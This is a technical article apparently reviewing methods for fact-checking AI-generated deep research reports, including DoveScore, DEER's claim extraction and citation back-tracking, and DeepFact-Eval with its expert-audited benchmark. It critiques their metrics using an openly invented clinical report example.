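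The models tested on MontageLie are also old. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes a small experiment in which models received contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places. They could infer a position or point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of 380 cases, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini did so in 91% and 99%. Newer reasoning models might do much better on MontageLie, although a list of positions is far simpler than a story and its source. No re-test with such models appears to have been published.

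### Checking the facts and their order

DoveScore adds a check of order to the usual claim-by-claim method:

1. A model splits the text into event facts, which happen at a particular time, and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
2. It checks each fact against the source.
3. It sorts the correct events twice, once by the chronology in the source and once by the chronology in the text.
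4. The program compares the two lists and combines the results.

If *S*ᴇ is the share of event facts that are correct, *S*ᴅ the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and *S*ᴇᴏ is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists, then:

DoveScore = *α* × *S*ᴇ × *S*ᴇᴏ + (1 − *α*) × *S*ᴅ

The weight *α* is the proportion of facts that are events. Suppose the misleading story also mentions that Amy is beautiful, which the source confirms. The text then has three events and one description, so *α* is 3/4. All four facts are correct, but two of the three event pairs are reversed, so *S*ᴇᴏ is 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1, or 50%. FActScore would give the same text 100%.

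On average, DoveScore did 8.6 points better than AlignScore, the best of the existing claim-by-claim methods, and 14.8 points better than FActScore. It beat GPT-4o-mini's simple whole-text judgement by only one point, and did slightly worse on the extreme level. Its main advantage over the whole-text judge is therefore that it can show which facts or events are wrong.

Sorting mistakes could explain the weak result on the extreme level. In a story with ten events, an extreme lie reverses three to six pairs of events. If the model puts one event three places too early when it sorts a correct text, that also reverses three pairs, so the correct text loses as much of its score as a lie would. Zheng and colleagues say sorting is the part of the method that most needs further research.

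DoveScore also counts every reversed pair equally, so swapping two unrelated errands lowers the score as much as swapping a crime and its motive. Because the formula measures only order in time, it has no term for a false cause or an unfair comparison between correctly ordered facts.

### How research reports differ from stories

A research report can also mislead through the order of its statements. Suppose a clinic's relapse rate halved before it began prescribing zelmarin, the invented drug in the relapse report. A report that mentions the prescriptions first would imply that the drug worked, although both statements are true. Zheng and colleagues give medical reports as a possible use for DoveScore, since reversing the order of a treatment and the relief of a symptom changes the meaning.

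But reports often date their events. If the report put the fall in relapses in the wrong year, a claim-by-claim check could catch the error. Reports are also usually organised by topic, so the order of their sentences implies less about when events happened. DoveScore would also be hard to apply, because it needs a source that establishes the order of all the events. A deep research report may take one event from a company announcement and the next from a medical journal, with no source that mentions both.

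Other relations between claims may matter more in reports. Zhao and colleagues, who developed ReportLogic, describe a generated report on the market for cell lysis devices, which laboratories use to break cells open. The report attributes rising demand to growth in the biomedical industry and to government policy. Both factors may be real, but the report does not explain how either leads laboratories to buy more devices.

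*Super Research* (2026) proposes a score for the links between facts and conclusions. The score is the share of conclusions fully supported by unbroken chains of citations, multiplied by a measure of how much of the evidence graph the report covers. If eight of ten conclusions had such support and coverage was 75%, the score would be 60%. This score addresses the problem in the market report more closely than checking the order of events does.

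Results on MontageLie are little evidence of how well a model would find contradictions between a report's sections, tables and conclusions. The misleading story about Amy is consistent with itself, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the story with its source. A reader can spot the two conflicting figures in the relapse report without any source, but only by comparing sentences 40 and 75.

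### Measurements of contradictions inside reports

According to *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), researchers have been building datasets of self-contradictory documents since at least 2021. They created the contradictions in the early datasets by altering existing text. Measurements on deep research reports followed in 2026.

In *TVIR*, GPT-5.2 counted the contradictions in reports nine systems wrote for the same 100 tasks, then converted each count into a score, with higher scores for fewer contradictions. GPT-5.2 also scored how well the cited sources supported the reports' statements. Three of the nine systems are versions of TVIR-Agent, the team's own report writer.

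| System | Internal consistency (0–100) | Citation support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus-1.6 | 92.4 | 45.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch | 89.2 | 17.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 15.0 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 84.6 | 35.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet with search | 84.0 | 47.5 |
| TVIR-Agent (Qwen3-Max) | 83.0 | 53.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 44.6 |
| TVIR-Agent (GLM-4.7) | 80.2 | 68.6 |
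| TVIR-Agent (Claude-4.5-Sonnet) | 76.2 | 51.2 |

Gemini's reports had the weakest citation support but the third-best consistency, while the system with the best citation support came second to last on consistency.

*TVIR* suggests that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. The way TVIR-Agent writes may also contribute, because it produces one section at a time and receives only the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the earlier sections, not their full text. Like some fact-checkers, it works from a narrow window, so a figure in a late section can conflict with an earlier one that is no longer in the model's input.

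These scores come from a single model's count. Only the combined text score was compared with human reviewers, and consistency is one of its five parts. People also find consistency hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues asked trained experts to compare pairs of reports on eight aspects of logic, with guidance written for each pair. The experts agreed least on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for the other seven aspects. They may have overlooked contradictions in long texts, or disagreed about whether two statements conflicted.

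In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues planted defects in reports, with each defect affecting one aspect of logic, and counted how often a model preferred the damaged report. DeepSeek-V3 often did so for nearly every type of defect, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so much less often. The reasoning model o3 had particular trouble with missing links between evidence and conclusions and with poorly connected passages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it filled the gaps with its own inferences. Stronger reasoning may therefore help a model notice an outright contradiction but also lead it to overlook a missing argument.

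### Finding the two sentences that conflict

Searching a report with 300 claims for contradictions by comparing every claim with every other takes 44,850 comparisons. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reduces this work for long AI-written stories. Its checker, which runs on o4-mini, extracts passages that are likely to conflict, in five categories such as timeline and characterisation, then compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it records a quotation, a position and a reason. A version for reports would need other categories, such as quantities, dates and definitions.

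*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* instead turns the text into a graph. Its program connects facts that share an entity or a qualifier, such as a date or a place, even if they are far apart in the text, and looks for errors by reasoning along these connections.

In the relapse report, such a graph could link sentences 40 and 75 only if the program first identified which drug and patients sentence 40 refers to. A program that identified only the drug could wrongly flag two correct figures that refer to different patients.

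## DEER, which shows the full report and extracts claims from twenty sentences at a time

DEER's fact-checking module gives a model the full report each time but asks it to extract claims from only 20 sentences at a time. For each claim, the model also notes which sentence cites the relevant source, so that a claim without a citation can use one from elsewhere in the report. Han and colleagues compared this method with collecting every citation in a window around the claim. The full-report method did slightly better, though not on every measure.

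### The extraction call

DEER splits the report into numbered sentences. Each model call contains the full report, followed by a batch of 20 target sentences, and the model may take claims only from the targets. If *D* is the report, *B*₁ to *B*ₘ are the batches and *E*(*D*, *B*ⱼ) is the set of claims from one call, the full set is:

*A* = *E*(*D*, *B*₁) ∪ *E*(*D*, *B*₂) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*D*, *B*ₘ)

Han and colleagues extract claims from twenty sentences at a time because models tend to leave out claims when they process a long document in one go. Batching also uses far fewer tokens than sending the full text once per sentence, as the fine-tuned version of VeriScore does. For a report with 9,200 tokens and 350 sentences, batching takes 18 calls and sends about 166,000 tokens of report text, compared with about 3.2 million when the full text is sent for each sentence.

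In the invented relapse report, sentence 40 ("The drug halved relapses in this group") is the last target in the second batch. Sentence 12, which describes the patients, is in the first batch, but the model can still read it in the full report, so it could write a claim that names both zelmarin and the adults who had relapsed at least twice in the past year.

To test extraction, human evaluators listed 728 claims from two reports, an average of 7.2 per paragraph. GPT-5 then judged how many of these the extracted claims covered.

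| Extractor | Target sentences per call | Human-listed claims covered | Claims per paragraph | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 96.3% | 7.9 | $1.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 92.7% | 7.1 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 92.2% | 5.5 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 90.7% | 5.2 | $0.10 |

Doubling the batch size lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.5 points, or about 11 of the 728 claims. Han and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini with batches of 20 because of the low price. The model had the full report in every row of the table, so the table shows only the effect of asking about more sentences at once. Measuring the effect of report context would require running the extractor on the same 20 sentences without the rest of the report, which Han and colleagues did not do. Two reports are also too few to show how much the results depend on subject or writing style.

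The coverage figures may also fail to reflect the errors that report context should prevent. The judge looked for each claim's core information, so it might count "The drug halved relapses" as covering a human-written claim that names zelmarin. One worked example in DEER's prompt even encourages vague claims. In it, "This is crucial" follows a sentence about urban green spaces cooling the air, and the expected claim is also "This is crucial", with "this" left unresolved. DEER's verifier does not receive the report, so it may be unable to determine what "this" refers to.

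### Six types of claim

The extractor also classifies each claim by whether it needs outside evidence and where the report cites that evidence. The examples are from Han and colleagues.

| Type | Description | Example | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | "Multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45% [1]." | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation in the same section or paragraph | "This efficiency improvement is due to the layered structure." | Yes |
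| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section or paragraph | "These findings confirm the results of earlier solar-cell studies." | Yes |
| D | Introduces or summarises the report's content | "In conclusion, this paper reviewed recent advances in solar technology." | No |
| E | Needs no citation | "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy." | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | "These panels can last for 50 years without degradation." | No |

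Sentence 40 describes a trial without citing it, but sentence 33 cites the same trial. Sentence 40 is therefore type B if the two sentences are in the same section and type C if they are not. If the report never cited the trial, sentence 40 would be type F.

GPT-5-mini was much less accurate at classifying claims by type than at finding them. With batches of 20 sentences, its F1 was 67.5% across the six types and 79.0% on the simpler task of deciding whether a claim belongs to types A to C. Mistakes in that decision matter most, because claims of types D to F never reach the verifier.

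The prompt may cause some of these mistakes. Under its rules, a claim is type C if the supporting citation is in an earlier section, but type F if the claim is specific and has no citation in its own sentence or the ones immediately before and after. Sentence 40 is seven sentences away from its citation, so both rules could apply. A model that followed the type F rule would leave the claim unchecked, even though the citation was in its input.

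### How back-tracking works

For a claim of type B or C, the extractor identifies the sentence that contains the relevant citation. Han and colleagues write the set of sources to check for sentence *s*ᵢ as:

*V*(*s*ᵢ) = *C*(*s*ᵢ) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*s*ₖ), for every *k* in *R*(*s*ᵢ)

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in a sentence, and *R*(*s*ᵢ) is the set of earlier sentences on which *s*ᵢ depends. Sentence 40 depends on sentence 12 for the patients, sentence 31 for the drug and sentence 33 for the trial. Only sentence 33 has a citation, so:

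*V*(*s*₄₀) = *C*(*s*₄₀) ∪ *C*(*s*₁₂) ∪ *C*(*s*₃₁) ∪ *C*(*s*₃₃) = ∅ ∪ ∅ ∪ ∅ ∪ {14} = {14}

DEER runs a simpler version, which records the position of one sentence for each claim and copies the citations from that sentence. This is enough for sentence 40, but a claim that compared zelmarin with a drug from another trial would need two sources. If the report cited the trials in separate sentences, DEER would copy only one of the two citations.

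Han and colleagues estimate that back-tracking raises the share of checkable claims from 62.5% to about 91%, which looks slightly optimistic. That would require finding the right citation for 76% of the claims that have none of their own. Back-tracking's measured recall was 73.8%, in a test that left out claims whose type the model got wrong.

The verifier still has to check the inherited source. For the solar-cell claim of type B, the source could confirm the efficiency above 45% without mentioning the layered structure.

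### A small win over the sliding window

Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 claims of types B and C that the model had classified correctly. For each one, they compared the citations that back-tracking chose with those that human evaluators had linked to the claim. The baseline was a sliding window, which collects every citation within a set distance of the claim.

Suppose the evaluators linked sentence 40 to source 14, and a window returned sources 13 and 14. Precision would be 50% and recall 100%. The Jaccard index, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either list, would be 50%. The table shows averages across claims. The last column was calculated from the average precision and recall and is not a figure from the study.

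| Method | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-tracking | 70.7% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Window of 5 | 68.2% | 68.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| Window of 10 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Window of 15 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 93.4% | 70.2% |

Back-tracking had the best precision and Jaccard index but the lowest recall, and its F1 was slightly lower than that of the windows of five and ten. Han and colleagues conclude that back-tracking offers the best balance, which is true only if the Jaccard index is the right way to weigh the two kinds of error.

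For fact-checking, missing the right citation may be worse than adding a wrong one. Without source 14, the verifier would probably mark a true claim about zelmarin as unsupported. If it were given both 13 and 14, it would have to read an extra document but could still find the trial. At the rates in the table, back-tracking misses about 26% of the right citations and the window of 15 misses about 7%.

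Extra citations still take more work to check, and an irrelevant study with a similar result could make a false claim look supported. DEER also scores reports on the share of their citations that support the attached claims. If inherited citations count towards that score, a wide window would lower it unfairly. A compromise would be to check the back-tracked source first and read the others in the window only if that source does not support the claim. The study does not test this or report how the choice of method changes the final verdicts.

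The comparison also gives little evidence about how much of the report a model needs to read. Back-tracking uses a model to choose a citation, whereas the sliding window takes every citation in range. The higher precision could come from this selection rather than from reading the full report. A cleaner test would have the same model choose citations twice, once with the full report and once with only a few neighbouring sentences.

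The windows' high recall suggests that most of the missing citations were close by. If the window size counts every sentence in the window, a window of 15 reaches seven sentences in each direction. For sentence 40, it would start at sentence 33, just far enough back to include source 14. But claims with more distant citations may have been harder to classify, and if so, the test would have left many of them out.

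The windows' recall figures equal 73, 80 and 85 out of 91, but none matches a whole number of claims out of 131. The windows' averages may therefore cover fewer claims than the study states, which is another reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

### DeepScholar-Bench's shorter window

The baseline comes from *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested systems on writing the "related work" section of a research paper. A sentence scores 1 if the sources cited in it, or within *w* sentences before or after it, support everything it claims, and 0 otherwise. The report's claim coverage is the average of these scores. The judge, GPT-4o, also treats the description of the paper in the user's request as a source for every sentence.

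The main results use *w* = 1, so for sentence 40 the program would look for citations in sentences 39 to 41. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues raised *w* from 0 to 5, and claim coverage increased for every system. Even at *w* = 5, the window for sentence 40 would start at sentence 35 and miss source 14.

Some increase was inevitable, since a wider window can only give a sentence more sources that might support it. Patel and colleagues prefer a short window because readers struggle to check a claim when its citation is far away. Their measure therefore assesses how close a report's citations are to its claims, as well as whether the sources support them. DEER tries to find the source that the writer relied on, however far away the citation is. A report could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

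The short window also suits the task. The human-written sections in the benchmark average at least one citation per sentence, so the right source is usually close. Deep research reports may cite less often, and a low score could then mean either that claims lack support or that the supporting citations are outside the window. OpenAI's deep research system had a claim coverage of 13.8% on this benchmark, compared with 76.0% for a search agent running on Claude Opus 4. Some of OpenAI's unsupported sentences may have had a suitable citation two or more sentences away. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because only 39.9% of the system's citations supported even one claim in their own sentence.

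### Checking several claims against one source

Once DEER has a list of sources for each claim, it groups claims that share a source and checks up to 20 of them in one call. The verifier, also GPT-5-mini, receives the claims and text from the source. Han and colleagues tested the grouping and compared using full source documents with using only the passages most relevant to the claims.

| Claims per call | Source text | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
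|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full document | 87.3% | $12.84 |
| 10 | Full document | 90.9% | $3.65 |
| 10 | Retrieved passages | 83.1% | $0.95 |
| 20 | Full document | 91.6% | $3.46 |
| 20 | Retrieved passages | 87.3% | $0.95 |

Grouping reduced the cost by almost three-quarters because the model no longer had to reread the same document for every claim. It did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it, possibly because the claims provide context for each other. For example, the claims from sentences 33 and 40 would both go to the verifier with source 14. If the claim from sentence 40 still referred to "the drug", the claim from sentence 33 might show that this meant zelmarin.

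Full documents gave a higher F1 than retrieved passages, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found with ElementCheck. DEER still uses passages by default because they cost about a quarter as much. It selects two passages of about 1,000 tokens each.

Choosing four passages by keyword search recovered most of the difference, raising F1 to 90.2% at a cost of $1.30 per 1,000 claims. With the default two passages, high reasoning effort cost $3.34 and gave the same F1 as low effort.

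These differences are small because the test was small. Two human evaluators labelled 100 claims, with a kappa of 0.80, and found 82 supported and five unsupported. The sources for the other 13 were presumably inaccessible. With 87 usable claims, the gap between full documents and retrieved passages is about six verdicts.

F1 is also misleading here, because marking all 87 claims as supported would score 97.0%, more than any version of DEER's verifier. The default version judged 77.0% of the claims correctly and got 20 wrong. Only five claims were unsupported, so in at least 15 of those 20 cases it failed to accept a supported claim. DEER may therefore make reports look less reliable than they are, perhaps because the verifier is prompted to "be extremely strict".

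Han and colleagues tested whether the verifier could catch errors by changing numbers in supported claims or reversing their meaning. The default version was 88.5% accurate on the test set with these claims. This is better evidence that it can reject false claims, but these errors are fairly obvious. The test does not show whether the verifier would notice that a claim had extended a result from one group of patients to everyone with the illness.

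### What a citation check leaves out

Back-tracking addresses a common gap in how citation checkers handle uncited claims. According to a comparison by Han and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench ignores sentences without citations, while ResearcherBench counts them as lacking a source. ReportBench searches the web for evidence on uncited claims and takes a vote. DEER looks for a source elsewhere in the report, and if it finds none, it labels the claim type F and does not check it. Han and colleagues' slides on DEER give the example of a claim that solar panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. DEER does not run a web search, which might settle whether the claim is true.

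Two of DEER's scores show the consequence:

Claim factuality = (supported claims of types A to C) / (all claims of types A to C)

Evidence coverage = (claims of types A to C) / (all claims)

Suppose a report has 100 claims. Sixty are of types A to C, and the verifier finds support for 54 of them. Another 25 are of types D and E, and 15 are of type F. Claim factuality is 54 / 60, or 90%, and evidence coverage is 60 / 100, or 60%. Both scores would be the same whether the 15 type F claims were all false or all harmless statements of common knowledge.

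Misclassification can also raise a score, because a false claim that the extractor labels as type F instead of type C drops out of the factuality calculation. When Han and colleagues ran the module with three models on 90 reports, the models ranked the reports similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.90. This shows that the ranking depends little on the choice of model, but the ranking could still be wrong, since all three models worked within the same rules.

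Even with these gaps, comparing reports with their own sources can reveal many problems. Venkit's *DeepTRACE* audited generative search engines and deep research systems and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. But the sources can be wrong, so "claim factuality" is too strong a name for a measure of whether they support the report.

A citation check can also pass two claims that contradict each other. Sentence 75 of the relapse report says the drug reduced relapses by a third, while another sentence says by half. If both sentences cited source 14, DEER could send both claims to the verifier in the same call, and the trial would show which one was wrong. If sentence 75 cited a different paper that did report a third, DEER would check each claim against its own source and mark both as supported. DEER includes the full report in every extraction call but never prompts the model to compare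 the two sentences.

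## DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report before checking each sentence

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report before it checks a sentence, then searches for its own evidence, whereas DEER's verifier receives only a list of claims and text from the sources the report cites. Huang and colleagues released DeepFact-Eval with DeepFact-Bench, a set of expert-labelled sentences from deep research reports. DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of these sentences correctly, compared with 52.5% for VeriScore. The two programs also differ in their evidence, their searches and the unit they judge, so whole-report context may not explain all of the 31-point gap.

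### From a sentence to a verdict

DeepFact-Eval is an agent, so the model decides what to look up next. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by members of the team, outlines how it works. With the settings from the main experiments, the steps are:

1. The agent reads the target sentence together with the full report.
2. It plans searches to cover the relevant literature, with up to five queries per round.
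3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, summarises the full documents that the searches return. The agent can keep up to 40 sources.
4. If the summaries lack a detail that the verdict depends on, the agent puts a specific question to the document.
5. The agent either runs a second and last round of searches or gives a verdict with a written explanation.

Sentence 40 of the invented relapse report is "The drug halved relapses in this group." The agent could use the full report to identify the drug, the patients and the citation. A summary of the cited trial might give only the overall result, a one-fifth reduction in relapses. The agent could then search the paper for the result among patients with frequent relapses, which would show whether the sentence is correct.

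DeepFact-Eval does not rewrite the claim in a separate step, because the model that judges the sentence has already read the text around it. The agent may still split a sentence into parts as it reasons. For example, one sentence stated that exact match and F1, two scores common in short question answering, become less suitable as answers get longer. DeepFact-Eval checked separately whether the scores are common for short answers and whether they work poorly for long ones, found different papers for each part, and gave a single verdict.

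The published mistakes have little to do with missing report context. In one, a sentence listed Natural Questions among datasets that require several steps of reasoning. The agent confirmed that a study had used Natural Questions but missed that its questions usually need only one step. In another, the agent accepted a paper's description of an earlier study without finding that the earlier study had done something else.

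One variant checks five or ten sentences together, which reduces the input from about 517,000 tokens per sentence to 131,000 or 94,000. A 9,200-token report accounts for little of the 517,000 unless the agent rereads it many times.

### The sentences in DeepFact-Bench

The benchmark contains 944 sentences from 20 reports. The development set has 323 sentences from five computer science reports, and the test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

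Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in these fields. Each expert wrote six research questions, and three systems wrote reports on them: OpenAI's deep research system, Gemini Deep Research and an open-source agent. The expert then chose one report from each system. Since there are fifteen reports, there were presumably five experts, one responsible for the labels in each field. The pilot study had suggested that a second annotator would help less than expected. Annotators from a related specialism often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

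The benchmark's sampling favoured sentences that were central to a report's argument, and sentences that another checker, SmolAgents running on GPT-4.1, had marked as unsupported. The share of errors in the benchmark is therefore not an estimate of how often deep research reports are wrong.

The researchers also altered some sentences to introduce errors. Of the 621 test sentences, 143 are micro-gold claims, which have known answers that the experts could not see, and 120 of these contain a planted error. Among the other 501 test sentences, 27.0% are unsupported. The full mix is therefore:

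Unsupported: 120 + 0.27 × 501 ≈ 255

Supported: 621 − 255 = 366, or 59%

A program that marked every sentence as supported would be right about 59% of the time. Its F1 would be 74%.

### Labels that a checker can challenge

Working alone, the experts correctly judged 87 of the 143 micro-gold claims (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. Huang and colleagues responded with Audit-then-Score, a procedure that lets a checker challenge the labels before it is scored.

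Each entry in version *B*ₜ of the benchmark holds a claim *c*, its report *d*, a verdict *y* and a written reason *ρ*. A challenger *M* reads the claim and the report and returns its own verdict and reason:

(*ŷ*, *ρ̂*) = *M*(*c*, *d*)

If *ŷ* differs from *y*, an auditor compares the two reasons and accepts the new verdict only if the challenger has the stronger case. The accepted changes, Δ*B*ₜ, produce the next version:

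*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ ⊕ Δ*B*ₜ

The challenger's score comes from the revised labels. For DeepFact-Bench, the experts audited three challengers in turn.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Experts' accuracy on micro-gold claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

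The three audits together took about a third of the experts' time. Amazon Science attributes the improvement to auditing being an easier task. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

The micro-gold set measures how well experts catch unsupported claims much better than it measures how well they recognize true ones. At least 120 of its 143 claims are unsupported, so an expert who rejected every claim would score at least 84%. The rise to 90.9% therefore shows mainly that the experts caught more planted errors. Accuracy could have risen even if they also became more likely to reject true statements, because at most 23 of the claims are true.

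### Three stages at which reports go wrong

DeepFact sorts errors into 22 types, grouped by the stage of research at which they arise. Collection errors include invented sources and findings credited to the wrong paper. Analysis errors include distorted numbers and results combined from studies that are not comparable. Generalisation errors extend a finding beyond its evidence, for example by dropping the condition under which it held.

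A checker can find some errors without context. For example, one planted error swaps the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, and the altered sentence names both. But two of the real errors show how a checker can depend on the surrounding text.

The first example is an analysis error in a report on language learning. The sentence states that "the study" linked hope and enjoyment to higher engagement, with a correlation of 0.798, while negative emotions reduced participation. The surrounding passage identifies "the study" as a 2025 study of achievement emotions. The correlation was real, but an expert who checked the study found that it had treated these emotions as a single measure, so it did not support the contrast between positive and negative ones. Without the passage, a checker could search for emotions and engagement and find a different study that did support the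 contrast.

The second is a generalisation error in a report on construction scheduling. The sentence states that "its" ability to learn flexible policies makes it the most promising approach when conditions change unpredictably. The preceding sentence shows that "it" is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The rest of the passage compares reinforcement learning with constraint programming and metaheuristics (general-purpose search methods). Recent reviews described reinforcement learning as promising but did not establish that it was better than the other two, so the expert chose "inconclusive".

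Both sentences depend on context, but most of it is close by. VeriScore's window of three sentences before and one after would be enough to identify reinforcement learning, though it might not include the rivals' names. These examples therefore show that a checker needs some context, but not that it needs the whole report.

### Accuracy on the test set

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with four older fact-checkers and two general research agents. Three of the fact-checkers, FactCheck-GPT, SAFE and VeriScore, split sentences into small claims. The fourth, FIRE, alternates between searching and checking whether it has enough evidence for a verdict. The research agents are GPT-Researcher, an open-source report writer, and SmolAgents, which uses a main agent that can send a second agent to search the web. All the results below use GPT-4.1.

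Precision and recall are for supported sentences. The fifth column is an estimate based on each program's accuracy and recall, assuming 60% of the sentences are supported. Costs for the first four programs were negligible.

| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported sentences caught | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 76% | – |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 61% | – |
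| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 79% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 59% | – |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | about 86% | about 56% | 87% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 24% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | 62% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 76% | $1.16 |

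The paper reports 58.0% precision and 86.7% recall for SmolAgents, but these figures fit its accuracy only if they describe the unsupported class, so the SmolAgents row in the table gives the values they imply for the supported class. The sampling may have put SmolAgents at a disadvantage, because it favoured sentences that SmolAgents had rejected, including those it had rejected wrongly.

All four older programs did slightly worse than a program that marked everything as supported would have done. They can still be useful, since that program would catch no errors. VeriScore caught about as large a share of the unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval did. It did worse overall almost entirely because it accepted only 37% of the true sentences, while DeepFact-Eval accepted 88%.

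GPT-Researcher has the opposite weakness. It accepted nearly every true sentence but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, often because a source covered the same topic without confirming the detail. Its accuracy is only about ten percentage points higher than if it had always answered "supported".

Grouping looks less attractive in these terms than it does from accuracy alone. The share of unsupported sentences that DeepFact-Eval caught fell from about 76% to 62% with groups of five and 57% with groups of ten. Recall stayed the same, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, but the cheaper settings save money mostly at the expense of finding errors, which is the main reason to run a fact-checker.

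The researchers used a paired bootstrap to test whether a few unusual reports explained the results. They drew 15 reports at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy of the two programs being compared. They did this 20,000 times. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points (95% interval 7.4 to 23.3) and SmolAgents by 15.0 points (95% interval 9.5 to 20.5).

The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which reports were included. However, the intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the method treats all 15 reports as independent even though each expert labelled three of them. The intervals also don't account for errors in the labels.

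### Why VeriScore rejected so many true sentences

Lost report context could explain many of VeriScore's wrong rejections, but two other differences between the programs would have the same effect.

One difference is the evidence available to each system. VeriScore has only the snippets from one query per claim, whereas DeepFact-Eval can send ten queries for a sentence and search full documents for details. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this difference. They argue that a claim in a research report rarely matches one passage word for word, because the support is often spread across a document. When a program that relies on snippets finds no match, it tends to reject the claim.

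SAFE's result fits this explanation. SAFE reads the full text when it revises a claim, yet it scored only 3.4 points higher than VeriScore and had almost the same low recall. More report context may do little for a checker that still reads only snippets. However, SAFE also differs from VeriScore in how it splits claims and searches.

More searching does not guarantee better verdicts either. With a larger search budget, GPT-Researcher's cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per sentence and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval in groups of ten cost less than the larger-budget GPT-Researcher and scored eight points higher. That advantage could come from asking detailed questions of documents just as easily as from reading the whole report.

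The other difference is the unit of verdict. DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence, while the older programs judge small claims. To compare them, the researchers marked a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. Suppose a true sentence contains three claims, and a program correctly accepts each with a probability of 80%. If the three verdicts are independent, the chance that the whole sentence passes is:

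0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

A program with 80% recall on claims would therefore have 51% recall on sentences with three claims, and 33% on sentences with five. VeriScore's recall of 37% could come from a recall of 72% on individual claims, if every sentence contained three.

Verdicts on claims from the same sentence are not fully independent. The claims often need the same source, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the real loss would be smaller than in this calculation. The rule is also consistent with the benchmark's definition of a supported sentence, which requires evidence for every factual part, so a perfect checker would lose no accuracy by following it. An imperfect checker that splits sentences, however, can reject a true sentence by misjudging any one of its claims. The same rule helps it reject unsupported sentences, sometimes for the wrong reason, which may be why VeriScore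 scores so well in that column.

Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning, which is partly why Wang and colleagues designed ElementCheck to start from whole sentences. DeepFact-Eval could therefore keep some of its advantage even if it read only the target sentence.

If SAFE labelled every claim in a sentence as irrelevant, the researchers also counted that sentence as an error, whatever the correct verdict was.

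No published run of DeepFact-Eval removes the whole-report step, so it is unknown how much that step contributes. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, giving four trained verifiers two different sets of evidence for the same 7,890 claims without changing the verifiers. But the two sets differed in order and in how closely they resembled the training data, as well as in content.

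A similar test for report context would run DeepFact-Eval twice on the 621 sentences, once with the full report and once with a window of five sentences. Both runs would use the same model and search limits and give a verdict on each sentence. The queries would still differ, because a model given the drug's name will search for it, but that is part of the effect of report context. Also giving both runs the same documents would show how much the context helps the model interpret evidence it already has.

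Such a test should also give separate results for planted and natural errors. A planted error can contradict an unaltered passage elsewhere in the report, which gives a checker with the full text an extra clue. A natural error may have no such passage to contradict, because the system that wrote the report could have repeated the mistake throughout. Planted errors make up almost half of the unsupported sentences in the test set.

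### Whether the labels favour DeepFact-Eval

The experts revised their labels twice after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and explanations, and the final labels were then used to score DeepFact-Eval. Verdicts from VeriScore, SAFE, FIRE and GPT-Researcher were not used to challenge the labels. Huang and colleagues say they scored every program on the existing version of the benchmark because none of the baselines beat DeepFact-Eval on the micro-gold claims.

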